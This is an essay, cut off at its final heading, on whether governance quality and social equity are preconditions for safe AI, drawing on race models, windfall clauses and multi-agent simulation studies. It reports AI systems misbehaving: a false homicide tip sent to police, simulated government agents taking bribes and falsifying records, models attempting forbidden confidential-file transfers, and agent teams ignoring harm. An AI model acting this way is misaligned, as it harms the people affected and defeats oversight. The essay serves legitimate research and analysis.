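# Are good governance and social equity preconditions for safe AI development?

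## What does it mean to call governance and equity preconditions for safe AI?

A small number of companies make the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text, produce software and carry out tasks for users, and these systems affect most of the world. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped to write, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and wider effects such as those on work and human autonomy. Much of the work to reduce these risks is technical. Developers test models for dangerous abilities, train them to refuse certain requests and monitor what they do. Some writers focus instead on the society around developers, and argue that a corrupt state, a secretive company or a deeply unequal world cannot produce safe AI, however good its engineers are. If they are right, good governance and social equity are preconditions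 for safety.

### The terms

*Safe AI development* means building and deploying AI systems without causing severe, large-scale harm through accident, loss of control or misuse. In 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. California law gives figures for severe harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the state's law on advanced AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass harm, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

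*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that an AI system developed by Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, which presumably nobody intended. Alignment is only one part of safety, because a model that does what its user wants will also help a criminal.

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

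*Governance quality* is how competent, honest and accountable the institutions are that make and enforce rules, in states and in companies. Under SB 53, developers must report critical AI incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and the office reviews the reports. Whether that does any good depends on matters outside the statute: whether the office employs people who can understand the reports, whether a large company can pressure it, and whether anybody notices if it does nothing. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a common measure for whole states. The World Bank scores over 200 economies on six dimensions: how far citizens can choose their government and hold it to account, how safe that government is from violent overthrow, how well it runs public services, how well it regulates business,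 how far people follow the law, and how well the country controls corruption. The scores come from surveys and expert assessments, so they reflect perceptions of institutions, which ideology or recent events can sway.

*Institutional transparency* is how far an institution lets others see its decisions, risks and failures. Those others may be rivals, auditors or the public, and California's SB 53 requires different disclosures to different audiences. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks. About every three months, they must also give the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records act.

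*Social equity* is how fairly a society, or the world, distributes income, wealth, power and exposure to risk. New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* (2023) gives the example of people in developing countries who label training data and screen harmful content in precarious, low-wage jobs, while a handful of rich nations stand to collect most of the proceeds from AI. *Redistribution* means moving income, ownership or risk, by law or by pledge, from those who would otherwise hold it to others. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) found the plan short on detail.

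Governance and equity overlap in how power is distributed. The World Bank includes capture of the state by elites under control of corruption, and a country whose elites have captured the state distributes power unequally. But none of the World Bank's six dimensions of governance measures how a country distributes income or wealth, so a country could score well on all of them and still be very unequal. Evidence that good governance makes technology safer therefore doesn't support the same claim about equality.

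### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says there is no safe AI without equity may mean that equity is necessary for safety, that it makes safety more likely, or that it is part of what "safe" means. The same claim about governance can be read in these three ways.

The *necessity claim* is the only one of these that makes equity a precondition in the strict sense, meaning that safe AI development fails without it. Under this claim, the probability of safe development in an inequitable society is zero, or P(S | not E) = 0, where S is safe development and E is equity. One clear case of safety without equity refutes it. A fair and well-run country could still have a disaster without refuting it, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient.

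A clear counterexample needs a technology dangerous enough that keeping it safe was an achievement, a society that is plainly unequal (or, for the governance version, plainly badly governed), and a good safety record that is long enough to make luck a poor explanation. A case from another industry would still refute only the general principle that no dangerous technology can be safe in an unequal society. A defender could answer that AI is special, but would then need to explain why.

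The necessity claim is harder to support than to refute. Repeated failures in unequal societies would be suggestive, but the next unequal society might succeed. Defenders would have to explain why no technical measure or well-targeted rule could substitute for equity. They would also have to say how much equity is required, since no society is perfectly equal. If the claim demands complete equality, it implies that nobody can ever develop AI safely, a stronger conclusion than most of its defenders want.

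The *contribution claim* is the weaker claim that, other things equal, P(S | E) is greater than P(S | not E). Bengio and colleagues use the term "risk factor" for a condition that can make harm more likely or more severe. Their example is poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for malicious actors to obtain an AI system. On the contribution claim, inequality or corruption is also a risk factor. A single counterexample does not refute this claim, just as drivers who get home unhurt without seat belts do not refute the claim that seat belts save lives.

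Testing the contribution claim requires comparisons across many countries or companies, records from before and after a reform, or formal models of how developers behave. Confounding is a persistent problem because rich countries tend to have better institutions but also newer equipment and more engineers, and any of these could explain a lower accident rate. If comparisons that held wealth fixed found no difference in accidents, that would count heavily against the claim. A government deciding whether to put social reform ahead of AI also needs to know how large the effect is, because the claim would be true whether reform cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 1% (the figures are invented).

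Writers often call good governance and equity necessary for safe AI but argue only that they contribute to it. *Why we can't align AI until we align ourselves*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the necessity claim in its title. It argues that in a race, where the rewards for arriving first are large enough to tempt developers to spend less on safety, the pressure to deploy before a rival can override caution, even among people who mean well. That is a good reason to think racing raises the risk, but it does not follow that nobody could build safe AI until the racing stops.

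The *definitional claim* is about how to use a word, so accident records are not evidence for or against it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three conceptions of the field. In the broadest, AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. In the second, it deals mainly with catastrophes from future systems, and in the third, it is a branch of safety engineering and uses that discipline's methods. They prefer the broadest because, they argue, it explains what unites the field and would probably lead to less harm. Under that conception, bias, privacy and the private concentration of power are safety topics. "Alignment" also has a narrower and a broader meaning. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) contrasts technical alignment, in which a system carries out its operator's intentions, with "sociotechnical" alignment, in which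 AI and the institutions around it serve collective welfare.

Official usage of "safety" is also split. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading of safety. The International AI Safety Report covered bias in its 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

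Even the broad conception of safety covers less of equity than it first seems to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research as safety research if it aims to reduce harm from AI systems. They accept that much work on power, on legitimacy, and on justice for people whom AI has already harmed does not have this aim. In their sense, a hiring model that discriminates is a safety problem, but unequal land ownership in a country is one only if AI causes or worsens it.

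The definitional claim is easily mistaken for the necessity claim. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) argue that AI cannot be safe while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed. Most of their argument is about whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias, although the claim sounds like one about necessity. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by topic. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the sorting rule, since each paper could go into only one class and the definition of the ethics class already included discrimination. A more reliable figure is that only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race describe racial harm in safety terms. So researchers do mostly keep racial harm out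 of what they call safety. But a count of papers cannot show whether a lab in a racist society is more likely to lose control of a powerful model.

If the definition of safety includes equity, "no safety without equity" is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about biological weapons or loss of control. To test the necessity and contribution claims, we need the narrower definition of safety, in terms of severe, large-scale harm. Using it for this purpose does not imply that discrimination matters less.

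### Companies, countries and the world

Inside a company, the question concerns who can stop a release and whether staff who see a danger can report it. Anthropic (2026) describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body designed to help the company achieve its public benefit mission. A former justice of California's supreme court joined the trust in January 2026. Within a country, the question concerns laws, regulators and courts, and how the country shares wealth and power among its citizens. The US federal government has largely left AI companies to regulate themselves, according to VandeHei and Allen. But after the false tip in Philadelphia, the White House said that reporting security incidents and remedying any harm were not optional.

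Between countries, equity concerns who builds AI, who can use it and who has a say in the rules. Bengio and colleagues estimate that over 50% of the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In *Minding the AI Power Gap*, Gruver-Barr and LaForge (2023) note that most discussion of AI regulation takes place in nations with a combined 1.3 billion people, while 6.7 billion live in low- and middle-income countries.

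An answer at one level does not carry over to the next. A company with a strong board may work in a country with hardly any AI law, and two well-governed countries may race each other. The levels also matter at different stages of an AI system's life. New America counted nearly 300 large language models in 2023, half of them from the United States and 40% from China. Safe training of the most capable models therefore depends mostly on institutions in those two countries, whereas careless deployment and misuse can happen anywhere. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, was probably thinking of deployment and misuse when he wrote, in a foreword to the 2026 safety report, that AI safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness.

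### Narrow and wide reform

Narrow reform sets up or repairs an institution, such as an inspectorate, an audit duty or an incident-reporting rule, to address a particular hazard. Wide reform makes society as a whole more equal, less corrupt and more democratic. SB 53 is narrow because it requires frontier developers to publish and report information but does not change how income is distributed in California. Equity reforms can also be narrow, such as compensating people who live near a hazard.

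"Good governance is necessary" can mean that safe AI requires narrow reform, which would put somebody competent and honest in charge of checking the developers. It can also mean that safe AI requires wide reform to create a society with little corruption, which is a far more demanding claim. Whether narrow reform is enough depends on whether a single institution can work in bad surroundings, where an inspector may take bribes or a regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees (*regulatory capture*). Sometimes the surroundings determine the result. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which public health spending reduced child mortality only in countries with strong governance. If inspecting AI labs is like health spending in this respect, narrow reform will need wide reform to succeed, but it won't if a state can shield one honest agency from the rest of its administration.

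### The main camps

Some sources treat safety as inseparable from justice, or at least from the social setting of the technology. Silva, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) and The Conversation's *What is AI alignment?* take this view, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats safety as a property of whole systems, including their social and economic context. New America differs slightly in asking for "AI justice" in addition to AI safety, which makes them two goals, neither a precondition of the other.

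A second camp treats safety as an engineering problem. Its members tend to trace failures to badly specified objectives, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes. This view usually goes with *separability*, the claim that technical and regulatory work can achieve safety without wider social reform. The remaining camp wants only narrow institutions. California's law fits this camp's programme, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes as starting with structured transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation.

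## Can AI safety be treated as a technical problem apart from society?

The claim that AI safety is separable from society can mean three things, and an argument against one often does not refute the others. Car brakes illustrate the difference. *Separability by definition* means that an engineer can define a good brake by its stopping distance, without mentioning traffic law. *Separability by division of labour* means that engineers can improve brakes while a legislature debates speed limits, and the results will fit together afterwards. *Separability by cause* would mean that good brakes keep the roads safe whatever the speed limits and however drunk the drivers, which nobody would claim.

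For AI, separability by cause means that sound technical work makes AI safe under any institutions. If that is false, it supports the claim that good institutions contribute to safety, but does not yet show that they are necessary for it.

### The case for separation

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, a human assistant who mistakenly buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to please. He treats working out what is right and making the system well informed as separate problems. He prefers this narrow definition because broader ones include problems that he considers less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

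Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, and that "what the operator wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". Still, the definition lets a researcher ask whether a system is working for its operator without first settling whether the operator is a good person or lives in a just country. But alignment in this sense does not guarantee safety. Christiano acknowledges that an aligned system could make moral errors or build an unaligned successor by mistake.

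People who think AI safety can be treated as a separate technical problem still need others to handle the social questions. Engineers would work out how to make AI systems follow instructions, and legislatures and courts would decide who may give which instructions. Scientists have tried such a split before. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 worked out how to contain recombinant DNA in the laboratory and mostly left others to debate its social uses.

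A problem can become much easier when its parts can be solved separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need an average of about fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500, because he can find each setting separately. AI safety resembles the clicking safe if researchers can tell whether a technical measure works before anyone has solved the political problems.

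Few real systems divide into fully independent parts. Simon calls those that almost do *nearly decomposable*, and his example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after a few hours, though the rooms will still differ. After a few days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. The building is nearly decomposable because rᵢⱼ is large only between cubicles in the same room and never exceeds some small number ε between cubicles in different rooms. In the short run, each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each room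 does depend on the others, but only on their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to track how the building changes.

Technical work on AI and the society around it could be treated as two loosely connected systems. In the short term, a method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests works the same way whoever wins an election. Over the years, society affects the technical work through budgets, deadlines and decisions about what to test. Someone who thinks the two can be separated can accept all this and claim only that society's influence is weak enough for engineers to solve the technical problem before that influence matters.

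There are reasons to doubt that AI safety can be separated from society. Simon himself noted that consumption is an exception in the economy, because it has such strong links to most other sectors that economists cannot study it separately. A technology that most industries use might resemble consumption more than it resembles a single industry. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that in non-linear systems small initial differences can grow into large ones, which makes it hard to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. Most critics of separability point to a link between the technical problem and society that they think is too strong to ignore.

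### Can the choice of values wait?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues against the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people choose afterwards. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, suspects that the way engineers build a system favours some values over others. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This method suits theories like act utilitarianism, which holds that people should produce the greatest total happiness. It is harder to apply to rights, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do, and harder still to apply to theories that require people to justify their conduct by reasons, since the system would have to understand what a reason is.

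Even if a system learns values by watching people, somebody must choose whom it watches and whether to leave out sociopaths. People's choices can also be wrong, so data about them cannot settle what a system ought to do, however much is collected. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also links technical and value questions on practical grounds. A system that follows instructions needs different data from one that follows society's values, and the data differ in cost and reliability, which affects which techniques are feasible. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) says that separating technical from value questions is convenient for limiting the scope of a research paper, but warns that it obscures how the two interact.

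A defender can point out that, since 2020, language models have come to work with reasons expressed in ordinary language, and that Anthropic now sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have in a written document that it can revise. This looks much more like loading values in later than Gabriel's examples suggest.

Gabriel also offers a better reply to his own objection. He distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties a system to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from maximalist alignment, which seeks the best values for a whole society. He accepts that a system could be safe and reliable while falling well short of what is best. Utilitarians and believers in rights both oppose engineered pandemics, so engineers can probably start working to prevent one before philosophers settle their disagreements. Gabriel's objection to this division of labour is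 stronger where people disagree about fairness than where they all fear the same catastrophe.

### Whose goals?

Christiano's definition also leaves out everyone except the operator. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) therefore distinguish *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it pursues society's goals, taking account of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark's recommendation model keeps people engaged on a social network but also polarises them politically. If the polarisation dismays Mark, the model is not directly aligned, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind and keeps running it, identical software would be directly aligned but socially misaligned.

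The gap between the two kinds of alignment consists of *externalities*, effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated. If a system's operator does not care about these effects, making the system more obedient cannot remove them. This objection does not refute Christiano's definition, but it does count against separability by cause.

Defenders of separability can accept this and leave social alignment to governments. Korinek and Balwit also assign much of the work to governments, which would enforce existing norms against operators and write new ones where AI causes new kinds of harm. But a society has no single set of goals. Condorcet observed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kenneth Arrow later proved more generally that, short of dictatorship, no method reliably turns individual preferences into a complete and consistent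 ranking. Korinek and Balwit settle for a *partial ordering*. If nearly everyone ranks A above both B and C, a system should respect that, even if people cannot agree on B against C. This helps defenders of separability, because few if any political goals are closer to universal than avoiding mass death.

Social alignment needs a government that can restrain operators, but whether it also needs an equal society depends on how people choose to measure social welfare. One common measure, in its simplest form, adds up everyone's consumption and ignores who gets it, so a system could do well by this measure while making a society more unequal. Another measure looks only at the worst-off person.

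### Who will use the technique?

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, holds that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it. Companies use better control over their models to ship products sooner. An obedient system will help its operator build a dangerous system if asked. Critch wants researchers to think explicitly about how businesses and governments will apply their work. He does not conclude that safety research is bad, or even that speeding up AI is always bad.

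One objection to separating AI risks by cause is that a technique that reduces one risk can increase another, by an amount that depends on how well society polices misuse. As a hypothetical example, suppose a technique cuts the chance of losing control of an AI system from 10% to 4%. It also makes AI more useful to everybody, including criminals, so the chance of catastrophic misuse rises from 2% to 5%. Ignoring any overlap, the total risk falls from 12% to 9%. In a world that polices misuse badly, the chance of misuse might rise to 12% instead, and the total would rise to 16%.

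The defender can answer that the first set of figures is nearer the truth. If systems that escape everybody's intentions are much more dangerous than systems that obey the wrong people, more obedience helps on average. That may well be right, but it depends on a judgement about how people will use AI, which is already a crude social model. A better answer is that not every engineer has to make this judgement. Somebody else in the company or the field can make it and tell the others which results to hold back, so the division of labour survives.

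### Models and the systems around them

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that safety is not a property of a model. A phishing email, for example, may contain nothing harmful. The harm lies in the page it links to and the sender's purpose, and the model that writes the email has access to neither. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even well-run evaluations of a model cannot by themselves prevent harm once people use it, and the expertise to prevent that harm often lies outside the company that built the model.

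Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, approaches the question through system safety, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson helped to found. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he counts the people and institutions around the software as parts of an AI system, and treats safety as an *emergent property*, meaning a property of the whole system rather than of any single part. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he criticises the International AI Safety Report from this standpoint.

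The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argue in *AI safety on whose terms?* that only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies the technology together with its social setting, can truly limit AI's dangers. They were writing while Britain was putting £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models and large AI companies were cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger criticise the same British programme for seeking mainly technical experts. They give the example of cars that kill women at higher rates than men because engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average male body. Another example is the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood and often missed dangerously low levels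 in darker-skinned patients during the COVID pandemic.

These examples are good evidence that safety failures can have social causes, but they support less social reform than they seem to. A carmaker can buy crash-test dummies modeled on women without paying women the same as men, and a regulator can require manufacturers to test oximeters on darker skin. The designers lacked knowledge and a strong enough reason to look for it, and narrow reforms can supply both. A critic might answer that women's lower standing explains why nobody fixed the dummies sooner. If so, equality would have helped, but that doesn't show it was necessary.

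Emergence does not rule out technical solutions either, because a property can belong to a whole system and still depend mostly on one part. A model that lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon is less dangerous in almost anybody's hands, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim fits phishing better than it fits weapons. Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society reports Lazar's view that the best hope lies in combining deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. That would put engineers and social scientists on the same projects, though they would still do different work.

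### The same model under different institutions

If the critics are right about what causes harm, the same model should do more harm under some institutions than under others. Researchers can test this in simulation by rerunning a country with a different constitution, which they can't do with a real one.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had language models act as the institutions of a government, such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court, each with its own goals and powers. Another program passed messages between them and tracked events, but did not introduce temptations. The researchers wrote three constitutional templates, which they labelled communist, socialist and federal. The communist template concentrated executive power, the socialist one had an elected government, a parliament and a constitutional court, and the federal one separated the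 branches of government as the United States does. All three are stylised, and the researchers warn against reading the results as comparisons of real regimes.

A separate language model checked 28,112 stretches of transcript for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and blocked audits. A run counted as having a governance failure if any stretch crossed a set threshold. People also rated 200 of the stretches. They agreed with 82% of the model's flags, and the model flagged 74% of the cases they found. The table gives the percentage of runs with a governance failure.

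| Model | Communist template | Socialist template | Federal template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5 | 30 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The template made a very large difference for GPT-5 mini and Claude. It made almost none for Alibaba's three larger Qwen models, because nearly every run failed. It still affected how badly the 9B model behaved, with severe corruption in half of its runs under the socialist template and in all of them under the federal one.

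S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, at least for models that do not fail everywhere, and they call institutional design "a precondition for safe delegation". Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs. The exact 95% confidence interval is from under 1% to about 45% for one failure in ten, and from about 44% to 97% for eight in ten, so Claude's gap is probably real but could be much smaller. The ranking of structure over model also depends on which models are compared. Under the same template, GPT-5 mini and Claude differ by at most 47.5 points. When the smallest Qwen model is included, the choice of model makes a difference of up to 60 points, while the template makes a difference of only 30 points for that Qwen model.

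Claude failed most often under the federal template, which had the most elaborate checks and balances. That template also had 28 agents, compared with 23 and 21 in the others, so it may have produced more text and therefore more chances for one bad passage.

S P and Kumaraguru suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm weak institutions. This doesn't fit well with the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than any of these Qwen models and responded strongly to the template. Perhaps the Qwen models were more likely to break rules under any template. If so, the better template did little to improve a model prone to breaking rules, which supports treating safety as a technical problem. Claude also completed six of its ten runs under the communist template without a failure, so concentrated power did not make failure certain.

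Those templates differ in many ways, whereas Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, changed only one rule of a game. Three agents, usually with unequal resources, had to contribute enough between them to reach a target, and the rule determined which of them the game would eliminate if they fell short. Across 33,924 games with seven models, changing the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

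Some of Chen's rules bear on equity. When the loss fell on the poorest agent, the others often let it happen, and the game eliminated a poorest agent in 30% to 87% of runs. That rule was not clearly the safest for any model in any setting. Making the richest agent bear the loss instead led to fewer eliminations for three models and more for the other four. For six of the seven models, the safest rule on average made the whole group share the risk, eliminating nobody until the end and then everybody if the group had failed.

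An institution can also be very small. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, reports a suite of 5,280 episodes, most of them about a model that handles a confidential file for one organisation. A specialist at another organisation could do better work on the file, but sending it there required approval. The main experiment compared six arrangements, with 384 episodes each:

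| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| No stated rule | 12.0% |
| Brief written rule | 7.0% |
| Detailed written rule | 0% |
| Detailed rule plus the original permission | 1.8% |
| Automatic check against a changeable record | 5.7% |
| Automatic check against the original permission | 0% |

The models committed no violations under either the detailed rule or the better check. Under the detailed rule, they never attempted a forbidden transfer. Under the better check, they attempted forbidden transfers in 51 episodes, but the check stopped every attempt, and in 44 of those episodes the model went on to finish the job properly. Zero violations in 384 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations under the weaker check.

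This experiment partly supports both sides. The institution clearly changed the outcome, which is evidence against separability by cause. But the institution was a few sentences or a piece of software, which engineers can write without waiting for society to become less corrupt or more equal.

How the agents were organised mattered even when each one behaved well on its own. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models by having them build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders running the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study,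 the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two older or smaller models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts and tested the whole program less often. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. Giving one agent responsibility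 and authority for the safety of the whole program, together with a shared written statement of the safety requirements, worked best.

This result counts against inferring safety from alignment in Christiano's sense. The agents were cooperating and mostly doing what their manager had asked, and the same model had made safer choices when it worked alone. The remedy, a change to the team's organisation, was again modest. Because all the agents shared a goal, the study bears more on negligence than on corruption.

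### From simulated institutions to human ones

In a simulation, researchers can change one rule and keep the rest the same, which they can't do when comparing countries. So when outcomes change in Chen's games, the rule change is the cause. This refutes separability by cause for groups of AI agents, at least in those settings. The finding matters in practice because companies increasingly run agents in teams.

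Applying the results to people is much riskier, because a corrupt official is moved by money and the fear of prison, and a language model choosing a treasury's next move has neither motive. The model may also be acting out a familiar story, since the human writing it learned from includes plenty about corrupt politburos. S P and Kumaraguru saw broadly the same failures when they removed the political labels in some extra runs, but they tried this only with GPT-5 mini. Wording alone can also have large effects. In Chen's single-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent's elimination rate was 22% when the rule did not name the victim and 81% when it did, although the payoffs were identical.

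The simulations also can't test the central claim about developers, because in each one researchers placed an already trained model in an institution. None tested whether a corrupt ministry, a secretive company or a very unequal country would train a more dangerous model.

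## Would sharing the profits of AI make developers more careful?

Formal models of competition cover the stage that those simulations left out, when developers decide how careful to be while building a system. These models usually treat AI development as a race. If the prize for finishing first tempts developers to neglect safety, sharing part of it should weaken that temptation and make AI safer.

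### Why a leader cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of AI development as a race between teams. Each team has a *capability* c, which is how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a *safety level* s between 0 and 1. Its *score* is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

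Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, which often makes the race more dangerous, and the best team leads the next by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − D. Winning is therefore worth almost s − D to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team stays behind if losing is worth at least as much as winning, which is true when s is at most D/e. So the leader chooses s = D/e if its lead is smaller than e, and full safety if its lead is larger.

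With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.40, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader tried 0.60 instead, the second team could win with a level just under 0.40. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.40 to the second team, while losing would be worth 0.30, so it would cut its precautions and overtake the leader. The leader therefore stays at 0.40, although it would prefer to be safer.

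A larger lead makes the winner safer, and so does lower enmity. Extra teams raise the risk because the best two are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 0.5, the formula gives an average disaster risk of 22.9% with two teams and 45.2% with five. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, but they do not mention sharing profits.

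### Giving away part of the prize

That idea came from O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*. Under a windfall clause, AI companies make a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits become extraordinarily large. The main purpose was fairness, since the money would help people who lose their jobs to AI and keep a few shareholders from gaining most of the wealth and political influence. In the version the paper sketches, a company gives 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. O'Keefe and his colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached even 1% of world output.

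*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the Armstrong race model by having the winner give away a promised share t of the prize. The parameter w measures how little firms value the donated money. At w = 0 they value it as much as their own profit, and at w = 1 it is worth nothing to them, the same as a disaster. The donated part is worth the same to a firm whether it wins or loses, so it gives no firm a reason to race. Enmity falls to (1 − t)/(1 − tw) of its original level, and the leader can choose a higher safety level.

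In the example above, if w = 0.2 and the winner gives away half the prize, the factor is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which reduces enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader's safety level is then 0.2/0.28, or about 0.72. The table gives the results for other shares. Its last column is the average risk for two firms with capabilities between 0 and 2.

| Share of the prize given away | Leader's safety level with a lead of 0.2 | Leader's expected payoff | Average disaster risk |
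|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 22.9% |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 22.1% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 21.2% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 13.2% |
| About 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 9.7% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0% |

The average risk is lower than the 60% in the example because many races have a larger lead. At 65%, some risk remains from races where the lead is below 0.2.

A 65% profit-sharing clause more than doubles the leader's expected payoff, because the leader is now certain to survive to collect the prize, even though it keeps a smaller part of it. Bova and colleagues find that whenever some clause benefits a leader who knows the state of the race, the leader prefers the smallest clause that guarantees full safety.

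But a small share achieves very little. Giving away 5% lowers the average risk by less than one percentage point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a public fund that would hold 5% of each major American lab (Quartz, 2026), while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock (Fortune, 2026). These figures only illustrate scale, because equity pledges differ from the share in the model. They take shares from a company before anybody has won, whereas a windfall clause takes profits from the winner. The sketched windfall clause is also weak by this standard, because even a company whose profits equalled world output would give away only about 47% under its brackets, well short of 65%.

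### How much of the danger comes from the prize?

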